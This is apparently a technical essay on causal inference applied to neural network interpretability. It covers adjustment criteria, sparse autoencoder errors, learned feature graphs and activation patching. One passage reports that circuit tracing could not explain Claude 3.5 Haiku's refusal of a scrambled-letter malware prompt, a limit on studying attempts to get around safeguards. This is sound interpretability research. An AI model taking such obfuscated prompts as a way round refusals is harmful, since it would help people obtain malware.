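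A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each made of many units, or neurons. For a given input, each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations before it. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. A transformer layer has two main blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Each block computes its output from the residual stream and adds the result back to it, so whatever was already in the stream also bypasses the block, through what is called a skip connection. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the common view that the stream preserves information from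 one layer to the next.

Researchers often test whether activations contain a concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses recorded activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French.

### The network as a causal model

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat a network's own wiring as the full causal graph, with every unit a possible mediator between input and output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a structural causal model. With I for the input, H₁ and H₂ for two layers and Y for the output, the equations are

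H₁ = f₁(I)  
H₂ = f₂(H₁)  
Y = f₃(H₂)

A study of patients differs in two ways. Its graph is a hypothesis, whereas engineers know a network's wiring exactly. And each variable in a patient has a disturbance of its own, whereas the only random variable in Asiaee's model is the input. Once we fix the input, we fix every activation. (A language model may pick its next token at random, but the text so far determines the probabilities.)

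Back-door adjustment relies on disturbances to vary the treatment among cases where its causes have the same values. Activations inside a network have no disturbances, so they don't vary once the values of their causes are set.

Anyone with access to the network can avoid this problem for a single unit by setting its activation and rerunning the network, as a later section explains. The criteria matter for claims based only on recorded activations.

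The criteria also work well at the input, where researchers can control what varies. *ICON decomposition* (2026) measures how strongly concepts in an image affect a hidden layer, using images generated from a known causal graph with 100 concepts. Of these, 85 have no causal path to the image and so cannot affect the network. The other 15 have no causes in the graph, so they have no back-door paths and the empty set is a valid adjustment set.

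### Back-door adjustment inside the network

The next results follow from the definitions in earlier sections, not from experiments. Suppose a researcher records the units of one MLP and the output Y, and wants to know the effect of one unit, A, on Y. Everything upstream, including the input, is a hidden common cause of the recorded units and also influences Y through the skip connection around the MLP. A and Y therefore form a bow, and no formula can recover the effect from these recordings.

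Knowing that A is a fixed function of its causes does not make its effect on Y identifiable in the bow. We can rewrite any model of the bow so that one hidden variable, representing the whole input, determines both A and Y. The two models that agreed on the data but disagreed on the effect are therefore still possible. Such knowledge can make some other effects identifiable, as Chen and Darwiche showed, and *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) uses their method of removing fixed-function variables from a graph before applying standard tests.

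Adjusting for all the other recorded units blocks every back-door path from A to Y if nothing bypasses the recorded layer, because each path then runs through one of those units. This holds, for example, if the researcher records the entire residual stream between two layers at every token. But positivity requires A to vary among inputs that produce the same activation in every other unit. With thousands of units, this requirement usually fails because the other activations determine the input, and therefore A. D'Amour found the same obstacle in studies of many treatments, where the treatments together can determine the hidden variable.

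Recording the preceding layer, L, seems a better plan. It contains all of A's direct causes, so it blocks every back-door path and the formula is

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_l P(y | a, l) P(l).

A is a fixed function of L, the activations of the preceding layer. If A is on for 30% of inputs, the effect of switching it on for all inputs depends on P(y | a, l) at the values of L produced by the other 70%. A is always off at those values, so these probabilities can't be estimated from recordings. Without further assumptions, they could be anything from 0 to 1, which leaves only the bounds that hold for every causal graph. Recording the whole preceding layer therefore gives no tighter bounds on the effect of A than recording A and Y alone.

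Chen and Darwiche describe this conflict between positivity and fixed functions. They also prove that a treatment's effect on its descendants cannot be identified unless we can assume that every value of the treatment has positive probability. This matters for networks because researchers often ask what would happen if an activation were zero, and a unit may never produce exactly zero on real inputs.

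Adjustment can still work when activations are deterministic. Suppose A depends on two units, L₁ and L₂, and only L₁ influences the output by another route. Adjusting for L₁ alone blocks the back-door paths. If L₂ varies among inputs with the same L₁, then A varies too, and L₂ supplies the variation that a random disturbance would otherwise provide. This requires sparse connections, because in a fully connected layer L₂ would also influence the output by other routes.

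Taking a whole layer as the treatment causes a related problem if a skip connection bypasses it. For example, the input's language may influence the output around the layer and also be readable from the layer's activations. Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021) study this kind of case in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, where the confounder z is a fixed function h(t) of the treatment t. In their example, the outcome is z + h(t). Since z and h(t) are always equal, any formula αz + βh(t) with α + β = 2 fits the data perfectly. The data are therefore consistent both with the treatment having no effect (α = 2) and with it producing the whole outcome (β = 2).

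Puli and colleagues show that an analyst can still estimate some narrower effects, those of properties of the treatment that vary while the confounder stays fixed. If the confounder is a text's language, for example, an analyst could estimate the effect of the overall size of a layer's activations, provided this size varies among French texts, but not the effect of whatever part of the activations distinguishes French from English.

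### A toy network

A unit's recorded activations can match a network's output exactly even when the unit has no effect on that output. Suppose half of a network's input texts are in French and the rest are in English. Units A and B both receive the text, and each equals 1 for French and 0 for English. The output copies A, and the connection from B to the output has weight zero.

| | French text | English text |
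|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 0 |
| Unit B | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | 0 |
| Output if we set A to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output if we set B to 0 | 1 | 0 |

A probe on either unit identifies French texts perfectly, though only A affects the output. The first three rows would look the same if the output copied B instead, so recording more texts cannot show which unit affects the output.

Recordings are more informative when the units sometimes disagree. Suppose each unit is wrong on 10% of the texts in each language, for unrelated reasons. Foreign names might cause errors in A, and accents might cause errors in B. A probe on either unit is then 90% accurate. The output is 1 for 82% of the texts that turn B on and 18% of the rest, a gap of 64 percentage points, even though B has no effect on the output. Adjusting for A removes the gap, because the output is the same for all texts with the same value of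 A. Adjusting for the text itself would leave nothing to compare, because each text determines B's value.

This adjustment works because all four combinations of A and B occur and no third unit influences the output. In a real layer, the analyst would have to adjust for many other units, and if some combination of them also registered accents, B would not vary once those units were held fixed.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) makes a similar point about an image-recognition network. A visual feature may help identify an object in one part of an image and be irrelevant to that object elsewhere, but the hidden activations represent the feature in both places.

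### The front-door formula inside the network

A front-door mediator must carry the treatment's whole effect, and skip connections make this unlikely for a single component. Suppose unit A adds its activation to the residual stream, a later MLP adds half that amount, and the output is the sum of the two. Raising A's activation by 1 raises the output by 1.5. With the MLP as the mediator, the front-door formula would give at most 0.5, because the other 1.0 reaches the output without passing through the MLP.

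A researcher could instead use the entire residual stream after some later layer as the mediator. This intercepts every path but violates the front-door criterion, which forbids an open back-door path between A and the mediator. The input also affects the stream through routes that bypass A, so it is a hidden common cause of A and the mediator.

More generally, the front-door formula requires the mediator M to vary independently of the treatment A, and inside a network no disturbance makes it do so. If M is a fixed function of A, the formula requires cases in which M takes its A = 1 value while A is 0, which never happens. If M also depends on other aspects of the input, those aspects must be independent of everything that influences A and must affect the output only through M. Language, topic and style are all related in ordinary text, so these conditions are implausible.

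Researchers who write their own inputs could supply the missing variation by building each prompt from parts drawn at random and independently. One part would influence A and the output, while another, such as a person's name, would influence only M. The researchers would still have to show that both A and the name affect the output only through M. These points follow from the front-door conditions, and neither the skip connection nor the lack of disturbances depends on how the network was trained.

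### Why determinism breaks faithfulness

Fixed functions also create independences that the graph does not imply. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain, relabeled here as A → B → C, where B is a fixed function of A. Holding A constant also holds B constant, so B and C are independent given A, even though B causes C. A and C are also independent given B, as in any chain. The PC algorithm therefore removes the edges between B and C and between A and C, leaving C with no causes.

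Every unit in a network is related to the preceding layer as B is to A, so an algorithm's faithfulness assumption is false when it learns the graph from recordings of complete layers. If fewer units are recorded, those in one layer may not determine those in the next, but the omitted units may then be hidden common causes, which violates causal sufficiency. The next section covers attempts to run such algorithms on features.

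### From units to features

So far, the variables have been units. Sharkey and colleagues explain that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts, because a single neuron or attention component often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore need different variables to find out whether a network's output depends on a concept such as the language of a text.

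A sparse autoencoder is one way to get them. It is a small model that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*,

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each direction vᵢ is a feature, and the nonnegative number fᵢ(x) measures how active that feature is. For any one input, most of these numbers are zero. The vector b is constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce. Training reduces the squared size of the error while keeping the number of active features low. The full list of features is the autoencoder's dictionary, and researchers choose its size before training.

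Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They usually work out what a feature represents after training, by looking at the texts that activate it.

### The error as a hidden variable

Later layers depend on the whole activation, including the error, so the error can influence the output just as the features can. The features and the error are all functions of x, so they share the same causes. If an analyst records only the features, the error is an unmeasured variable that influences the output and shares hidden causes with every feature, so each feature forms a bow with the output.

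Suppose a dictionary has a feature for French but none for formal style, so the information about style is left in the reconstruction error. Suppose also that only style affects the output. If 80% of French texts and 20% of English texts are formal, the French feature will seem to change the output by 60 percentage points, although its true effect is zero.

An analyst can compute the error by subtraction and adjust for it, but positivity then fails again. With the error and all other features held fixed, a feature can vary only if two inputs produce activations that differ only in that feature. This practically never happens, because each activation is a vector of hundreds or thousands of precise numbers.

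Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error is far from random in three open language models from Google and Meta, so it could do more harm than noise unrelated to the text. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the error from the activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. Depending on the autoencoder, the formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. A similar formula usually explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size, though less in the first and last layers. Some dependence was certain because the error is a function of the activation, but it was surprising that such a simple formula worked so well. This suggests that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some whole groups of directions.

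Engels and colleagues also tested whether the error affects the output. Leaving out either the linearly predictable part of the error or the remainder made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the size of the part left out. When the dictionary grew with the number of active features per token held fixed, the remainder stayed about the same size in the middle layers. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries will not eliminate the hidden variable.

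*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that if an autoencoder's features omit a concept responsible for unwanted behaviour, researchers have trouble suppressing that behaviour through those features.

### Putting the error in the graph

Marks and colleagues include the error in the causal graph. The nodes of their graphs, called feature circuits, are features and errors at particular places in the network. In one test, the network had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 nodes accounted for most of its performance on this task, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half.

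This comparison favors the features, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because an error node is a vector while a neuron is a single number. They therefore repeated the test without the error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream "severely disrupts the model", while removing those in the attention blocks and MLPs did less damage. An error node makes the graph more complete, but it combines everything the autoencoder missed into a single variable that nobody can interpret.

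*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, uses a related approach. It replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses features at one layer to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. It then builds an attribution graph for a single prompt, whose nodes are the tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the possible outputs. Including the errors makes the graph reproduce the model's activations and outputs exactly for that prompt.

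In these graphs, arrows lead out of the error nodes but none lead in. Ameisen and colleagues write that the errors "pop out of nowhere". An open-source version of the method, *circuit-tracer*, likewise computes the effects of errors on features and outputs but not what causes the errors.

In the actual network, the same earlier activations that determine the features also cause the errors. Leaving these arrows out does not affect the arithmetic for one prompt, since nothing varies, but it matters when the graph is used to predict an intervention, because changing an early feature can change later errors that the graph holds fixed. This conclusion is derived from how the graph is built, but it fits the results Ameisen and colleagues got when they altered activations. One layer later, the changes the graph predicted pointed in roughly the same direction as the real ones (a cosine similarity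 of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancy grew considerably over further layers. Fixed errors may be only part of the reason, since the graphs also hold attention patterns fixed.

### How large the error is

Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for their largest transcoders:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
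| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Even an error of 11.5% is significant, because errors enter at every layer and add up. With 10 million features, only 61% of the influence on the research model's output could be traced to the tokens of the prompt, and the other 39% came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the traceable share fell to 37%.

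The effect is also large when nothing corrects the errors. When the features replaced the MLPs, the research model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because they excluded those on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

Individual prompts can be much worse than the average. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters, and it refused. Features related to refusal were active, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. They expected a transcoder to do badly on such an unusual prompt. This seriously limits the use of features to investigate attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

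### When the variables depend on the dictionary

Some of the error consists of concepts that a larger dictionary would include. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an older language model. They counted a feature as missing from the smaller dictionary if its cosine similarity to every direction there was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) were missing from a dictionary of 768. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this, because 94% of features had a match when the two dictionaries were the same size.

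One of the missing features is active on the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger one. We would expect this if some of the information about the phrase had ended up in the error. Adding all 657 missing features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

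Much larger dictionaries reduced the error further but did not remove it. The largest one Leask and colleagues tested had 98,304 features, 128 times as many as the smallest, and its squared error was still 42% of the smallest one's.

Larger dictionaries also change which concepts count as single features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the nine combined features because it rewards using few features at a time.

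To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. On average it used four parts per feature, and together they explained 55% of the variation in the directions. The split is approximate, but it casts doubt on the idea that features in large dictionaries are indivisible.

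Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem with transcoders. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. They often group related features by hand, which they say probably loses information.

The back-door and front-door criteria take the list of variables as given, and do(x) requires a variable to set. In the dictionary of coloured shapes, no single variable represents "blue", which is a different problem from a hidden common cause. An analyst who wants to estimate the effect of "blue" must decide whether to turn blue squares into red squares, remove them or do something else, and each choice can have a different effect on the output.

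## Learning causal graphs from recorded activations

A network's architecture specifies how its units are connected, so nobody needs to learn this from data. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that even interventions on single neurons merely reproduce the known architecture. No such specification exists for features and concepts, so several groups of researchers have tried to learn their causal graph from data.

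### Arrows within one layer

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) fit a directed graph to features of GPT-2 Medium. They took 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks, recorded the residual stream at layer 12 of 24, and averaged it over the tokens of each question. A sparse autoencoder turned each average into 256 features, with exactly 13 active. They kept the 64 features that were active most often.

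Meherab and colleagues then looked for a table of weights W such that C ≈ CW, where each row of C lists the features for one question. A weight above 0.01 in row i and column j counts as an arrow from feature i to feature j. They used penalties to discourage surplus arrows and cycles, an approach they adapted from a method called DAGMA. The three graphs, one per benchmark, each have between 226 and 260 arrows.

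None of these arrows can represent one feature influencing another inside the network, because all 64 features come from the same layer and a network computes each layer from the layers before it. Averaging over tokens doesn't change this, since attention between tokens also carries information only from earlier layers to later ones. The correct graph over these features has only two-headed arrows, because the question and the first layers influence all the features.

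The method cannot draw a two-headed arrow, so it implicitly assumes causal sufficiency. Meherab and colleagues list the linear equations and the single layer among their limitations, but not hidden common causes. Fitting by least squares also makes the directions of the arrows doubtful. For two related features, the arrow into the one with the larger average squared activity removes more error than its reverse, whatever the true direction. If the averages are 1 and 4, it removes four times as much, and if they are equal, both arrows remove the same amount. The autoencoder also creates dependences of its own because it always keeps the 13 strongest features, so one can become active only if another drops out.

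To test the graphs, Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero in the fitted equations and measured the average change in the features its arrows point to. They paired the 20 features that had the most outgoing arrows with 20 random ones, divided the first feature's effect by the second's in each pair, capped the ratios at 10, and averaged them. The average was 5.65 for the features chosen using the graphs, 3.38 for those that varied most, 2.48 for the most active ones, and 1.03 for features chosen at random.

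The effect of removing a feature is calculated from the fitted weights, without intervening on GPT-2, so the score would be the same even if every weight reflected only a shared cause. Features can also score well simply because they have arrows. Many random features in a sparse graph have none, and the ratio then reaches its cap. If that happened in half the pairs and the effects were equal in the other half, the score would be 5.5. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap, but take this to mean that the reported score is too low.

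### Arrows between tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, add relations between tokens. They assume that the activations at token t are a linear mixture of concepts zₜ, which follow the equation

zₜ = Σ_τ B_τ zₜ₋τ + M zₜ + εₜ.

B_τ contains the influences of concepts τ tokens earlier, M those between concepts at the same token, and εₜ the noise. Song and colleagues prove that the activations determine both the concepts, up to their order and scale, and the causal graph, under these assumptions:

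- The noise is independent across concepts and tokens, which rules out hidden common causes.
- The concepts have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere.
- The distribution of the concepts responds to each earlier concept in enough different ways.
- No concept has a neighbour that is also joined to all of its other neighbours.
- Two concepts joined at the same token do not have identical causes at earlier tokens.

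Taken literally, the second assumption is false for a language model. A model's vocabulary often has about 50,000 tokens, so after any given text the next activation vector can take only that many values. The theorem also requires an invertible mixture, which limits the number of concepts to the number of activations. Song and colleagues applied the method to one layer of Pythia-160M, which has 768 activations per token, but most of their examples come from a version with 3,072 features.

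On artificial data that satisfied the method's assumptions, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones, even with 1,024 dimensions. Older methods with similar guarantees ran out of memory at a few hundred dimensions or fewer. This is an advance in scale, but these results show only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

For the language model, Song and colleagues used 50 million tokens of existing text. In legal documents, they found an arrow from a feature for "appeals" to one for "affirmed". They measured how much such an arrow stood out by dividing its coefficient by the standard deviation of all coefficients. This ratio was 19.95 for legal text, compared with 0.54 for ordinary autoencoder features combined with regression. For emails, the ratios were 2.66 and 0.74. A penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero raises this ratio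 by itself.

The arrow reflects that judges tend to write "affirmed" some way after "appeals". It cannot describe an influence inside the model, again because both features come from the same layer. The model also could not have passed the influence on by writing the next word, since people had already written the text. Changing the first feature would not change the second, though the arrow may be useful for describing what the model represents.

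### Graphs that respect the layers

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) avoids this mistake by allowing arrows only from earlier layers to later ones. The method looks for a few factors, each of which summarises some units and influences later units. The stated assumptions include causal sufficiency and faithfulness. Each factor must also have at least one unit that influences no other factor and at least one unit that no other factor influences.

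The training data included interventions as well as passive observations. In 13 kinds of simulation where at least part of the system was linear, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. When nothing was linear, the correlation fell to 0.63, partly because in theory the method can then recover each factor only up to an arbitrary distortion.

Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, and recorded all 96 hidden units in each network, 32 in each of three layers. Recording every hidden unit does not guarantee causal sufficiency, because the digits of the number influence the whole first layer and are not among the 96 variables. Adding the digits would solve that problem but would not restore faithfulness, which fails when units are fixed functions of earlier ones.

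Researchers can check a graph learned from passive recordings by comparing it with the results of interventions. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) does this for Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov switched off 120 features one at a time and recorded which later features changed. Most of the features that changed were also targets in an earlier graph, which linked features that tend to be active together. Kendiukhov takes this overlap as validation of both methods.

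| Layers | Changed features that were also co-activation targets | Co-activation targets as a share of all 4,608 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

The last column, calculated from Kendiukhov's counts, is the overlap we would expect if the changed features were chosen at random. The actual overlap is barely higher. The two graphs also shared no source features, so the comparison could not confirm any arrows.

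### Concepts that the model reports

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) takes its variables from a model's answers instead of its activations. The researchers had three language models classify texts. One task was to diagnose migraine, sinusitis or influenza from a patient's description. Each model generated concepts, such as fever and light sensitivity, then labeled which diagnoses each concept supported in each text.

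Ordinary texts cover few combinations of concepts, so the model also rewrote each text in a chain of small steps, each meant to change one concept. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues kept a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. They then ran σ-CG, an algorithm that allows for cycles and hidden common causes, on the enlarged collection to obtain a graph of the concepts and the classification.

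The method nevertheless relies on the strong assumption that the text affects the classification only through the listed concepts, which is the front-door requirement of full mediation. The results give some reason to doubt this. The models classified with randomness turned off, so if the concepts carried the whole effect, the ones with arrows into the diagnosis would determine it. A logistic regression on those concepts predicted the diagnosis correctly in only 63% to 67% of cases, compared with 33% for guessing. Either the concepts don't carry the whole effect or logistic regression is too simple to capture how the model combines them.

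The data collection can distort the graph too. If changing one concept tends to change three others, the filter rejects most of the rewrites that would reveal this. Some arrows may also be backwards, because the method doesn't allow arrows from the diagnosis to a concept. For example, a model that already favors migraine as the diagnosis may be more likely to output that a headache supports migraine.

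Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had no true graph to compare with, so they tested whether a variable's parents in the learned graph predicted it better than sets of concepts that omitted at least one parent. The parents did better than the average alternative in every setting, by 1 to 11 percentage points. But this is a test of association, and a variable's effects can predict it as well as its causes can. The alternatives also include very small sets, which provide less information. Researchers could run a more direct test with the rewritten texts, each of which is a small experiment on the input, by checking whether the classification changes when a single concept does.

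### Visible patterns and the model's answers

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test whether a structure visible in activations drives behaviour. They studied latent reasoning models, which work through a problem in a series of activation vectors, called latent thoughts, instead of written steps. Earlier researchers had seen what looked like reasoning in these vectors. In the model Coconut, the latent thoughts about a route-finding problem seemed to hold several candidate routes and then narrow them down. In another model, CODI, the latent thoughts about an arithmetic problem seemed to contain the intermediate results.

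Coconut and CODI both feed each thought back in to produce the next. Aswal and colleagues trained versions of them from GPT-2 Small, along with a control that had the same training as Coconut but no feedback. The control showed the same narrowing of routes as Coconut, and its activations contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's. Neither pattern is therefore evidence that the models reason through the feedback.

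They next removed the thoughts and measured how often the models still answered correctly:

| | Routes, with thoughts | Routes, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with altered training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

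Coconut's narrowing pattern was clear on the route problems, where the model did not need the thoughts. We would expect this if the prompt influenced both the thoughts and the answer, as the text did for the idle unit in the earlier toy network. On arithmetic, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without the thoughts, while the version with the altered training order improved.

A model's thoughts may affect its output even if it can do the task without them. To test this, Aswal and colleagues paired each problem with one that had a different answer, then ran the second problem while inserting activations from the first problem's run. On the route problems, inserting the thoughts' activations did not restore the first problem's output at all. On arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts' activations together restored more of that output than inserting the prompt's activations did, in every model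 except the control.

Finally, Aswal and colleagues amplified the thoughts by up to 100 times along the directions the models' errors were most sensitive to. This changed Coconut's and the control's route answers more often than amplifying random directions did. The thoughts can evidently influence these answers, though they normally don't. Aswal and colleagues warn that such interventions may push a model into unusual states. The main models were also small and had only six thoughts each.

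### Systems with known wiring

None of the graphs learned from a real model's recorded activations could be checked against a known correct graph. Neuroscientists, who also try to infer connections from activity, have tested their methods on artificial systems whose connections they know.

*Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* describes a method that, under ideal conditions, recovered the wiring of 1,000 simulated neurons with an error rate below 1%, using recordings of thousands of neurons in parallel. But in a real brain, most of the neurons that drive a recorded neuron are not recorded. According to *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, common ways of estimating how neurons influence one another produce systematic errors, partly because different parameter values fit the same recordings.

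Recording every unit does not remove all the errors. Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete studied simulated networks in which neurons strongly excite and inhibit one another. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) summarises their finding that inference typically produces false connections when variables are strongly correlated. This happens even in fully recorded networks if the statistical model differs from the process that generated the data, as it always does in practice.

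A small calculation shows why strong coupling matters so much. Suppose A influences B, C is an exact copy of B, and each has variance one. Suppose also that the recorded value of B contains a random error with variance 0.1. If we regress C on A and the recorded B, the coefficient of A should be zero, but it is

0.1r / (1.1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between A and B. At r = 0.3 the coefficient is 0.03, which is easy to dismiss. At r = 0.95 it is 0.48, a large connection that does not exist, and more data would only estimate it more precisely. Researchers can record a network's activations exactly, but a feature is an imperfect measurement of a concept, and linear equations only approximate what a network computes. Graphs over strongly correlated features should therefore contain false arrows of this kind, even with no hidden common causes.

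Das and Fiete propose an intervention that could reduce the bias. A simple input suppresses the network, and researchers then record while activity is far from its usual balance (Fiete Lab, *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution*, 2020). Das and Fiete suggest that simple correlations from such recordings could outperform sophisticated algorithms applied to ordinary recordings (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, 2020).

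In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) faced the problem of choosing variables. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, while it started up three video games, and could record every one of its 3,510 transistors. They averaged the activity in each of five regions of the chip to imitate brain recordings, then applied Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another's future.

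The method correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator and that the decoder affects the status bits. But for Donkey Kong it connected two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. These errors arose partly because the averages discard which transistors switched, and so lose most of what one region passes to another. The false connection may also come from a hidden common cause, since the chip's clock and the current instruction drive many regions at once and were not among the five signals. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The recording was complete, so the variables were hidden only because of how the researchers summarised it.

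Sparse autoencoders can also produce badly chosen variables. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a simulation with two concepts, where the second occurs only alongside the first, in a fifth of cases. An autoencoder with room for one feature learned a mixture of the two, with the second concept weighted about a quarter as much as the first. Any arrow from that feature could belong to either concept, and setting the feature would change both. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared learned features with 22 known ones. In a deliberately poor autoencoder, removing the best match had no effect for 17 of them, because the matching feature was already inactive. Yet one of these inactive features had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its target, enough to count as a successful match.

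Even interventions can mislead when they target the wrong variables. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected some games but not others, and a few were necessary for only one. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs performs a simple operation, such as addition, that the game happens to use, so calling it the Donkey Kong transistor would be misleading.

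## What interventions on activations settle

A researcher can measure the effect of changing a neural network's activation without a causal graph, by making the change, rerunning the network on the same input and comparing the outputs. In the same way, someone can disable a transistor to find out whether Donkey Kong still starts. The comparison gives the effect of that change on that input, even if there are hidden common causes upstream. It doesn't alone show what the activation represents, or how the network uses it when nobody intervenes.

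### Patching and ablation

Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many inputs. Activation patching replaces it with the value the same activation took on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To test whether some component helps to supply the city, a researcher can:

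1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the component's activation.
2. Start a second run on "The Colosseum is in".
3. When the second run reaches the component, replace its activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component influences which city it names.

Step 3 carries out do(x) literally. Write Y_a(i) for the output on input i when the researcher sets activation A to a. The network computes Y_a(i) directly, so the average effect over n inputs of changing A from a′ to a is

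(1/n) Σᵢ [Y_a(i) − Y_a′(i)].

Intervening on A lets the researcher compare two runs of the network on the same input. Everything upstream of A has the same value in both runs, so no common cause of A and the output can account for the difference. The researcher therefore doesn't need a front-door mediator or an adjustment set, which the back-door formula needs because it compares different inputs. Positivity isn't needed either, because the network can compute with a value of A that the input would never have produced. In the earlier toy network, units A and B had identical recordings, but setting each to zero showed that only A affected the output.

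If a network's output probabilities depend only on the prompt, a researcher can measure the effect of a change to its activations on a single prompt by running that prompt with and without the change. A clinical trial can't do this for a single patient, because no patient can both take a drug and go without it at the same time, so it compares averages.

The result still depends on the inputs and the replacement value. Replacing an activation with zero, with its average or with a patched value can have different effects. An effect averaged over sentences about landmarks is also weak evidence of how the component behaves in a legal contract.

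### Backup components

A component can matter even when removing it has no effect. Suppose component A writes the answer "Paris", and component B writes it only if A has not. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other still writes the answer, but removing both eliminates it. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that large language models contain such backups, which become active only when someone ablates another component.

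Researchers can look for backups by removing several components at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number removed. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads (the units that make up its attention blocks), which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

Intervening on one component at a time can also miss an effect that several components share. In a common test, GPT-2 Small has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone. The next word should be "Mary". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the place where the model stores which name came first. They patched in this information from a sentence with the names in the opposite order and counted how often the model gave the answer the patch should produce. In one layer, patching any single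 head produced that answer 0% of the time, which alone would have suggested that none of the heads mattered. Patching the two most important heads together did so less than 20% of the time, and patching the attention block's whole output did so about 48% of the time.

### Patches that open a dormant path

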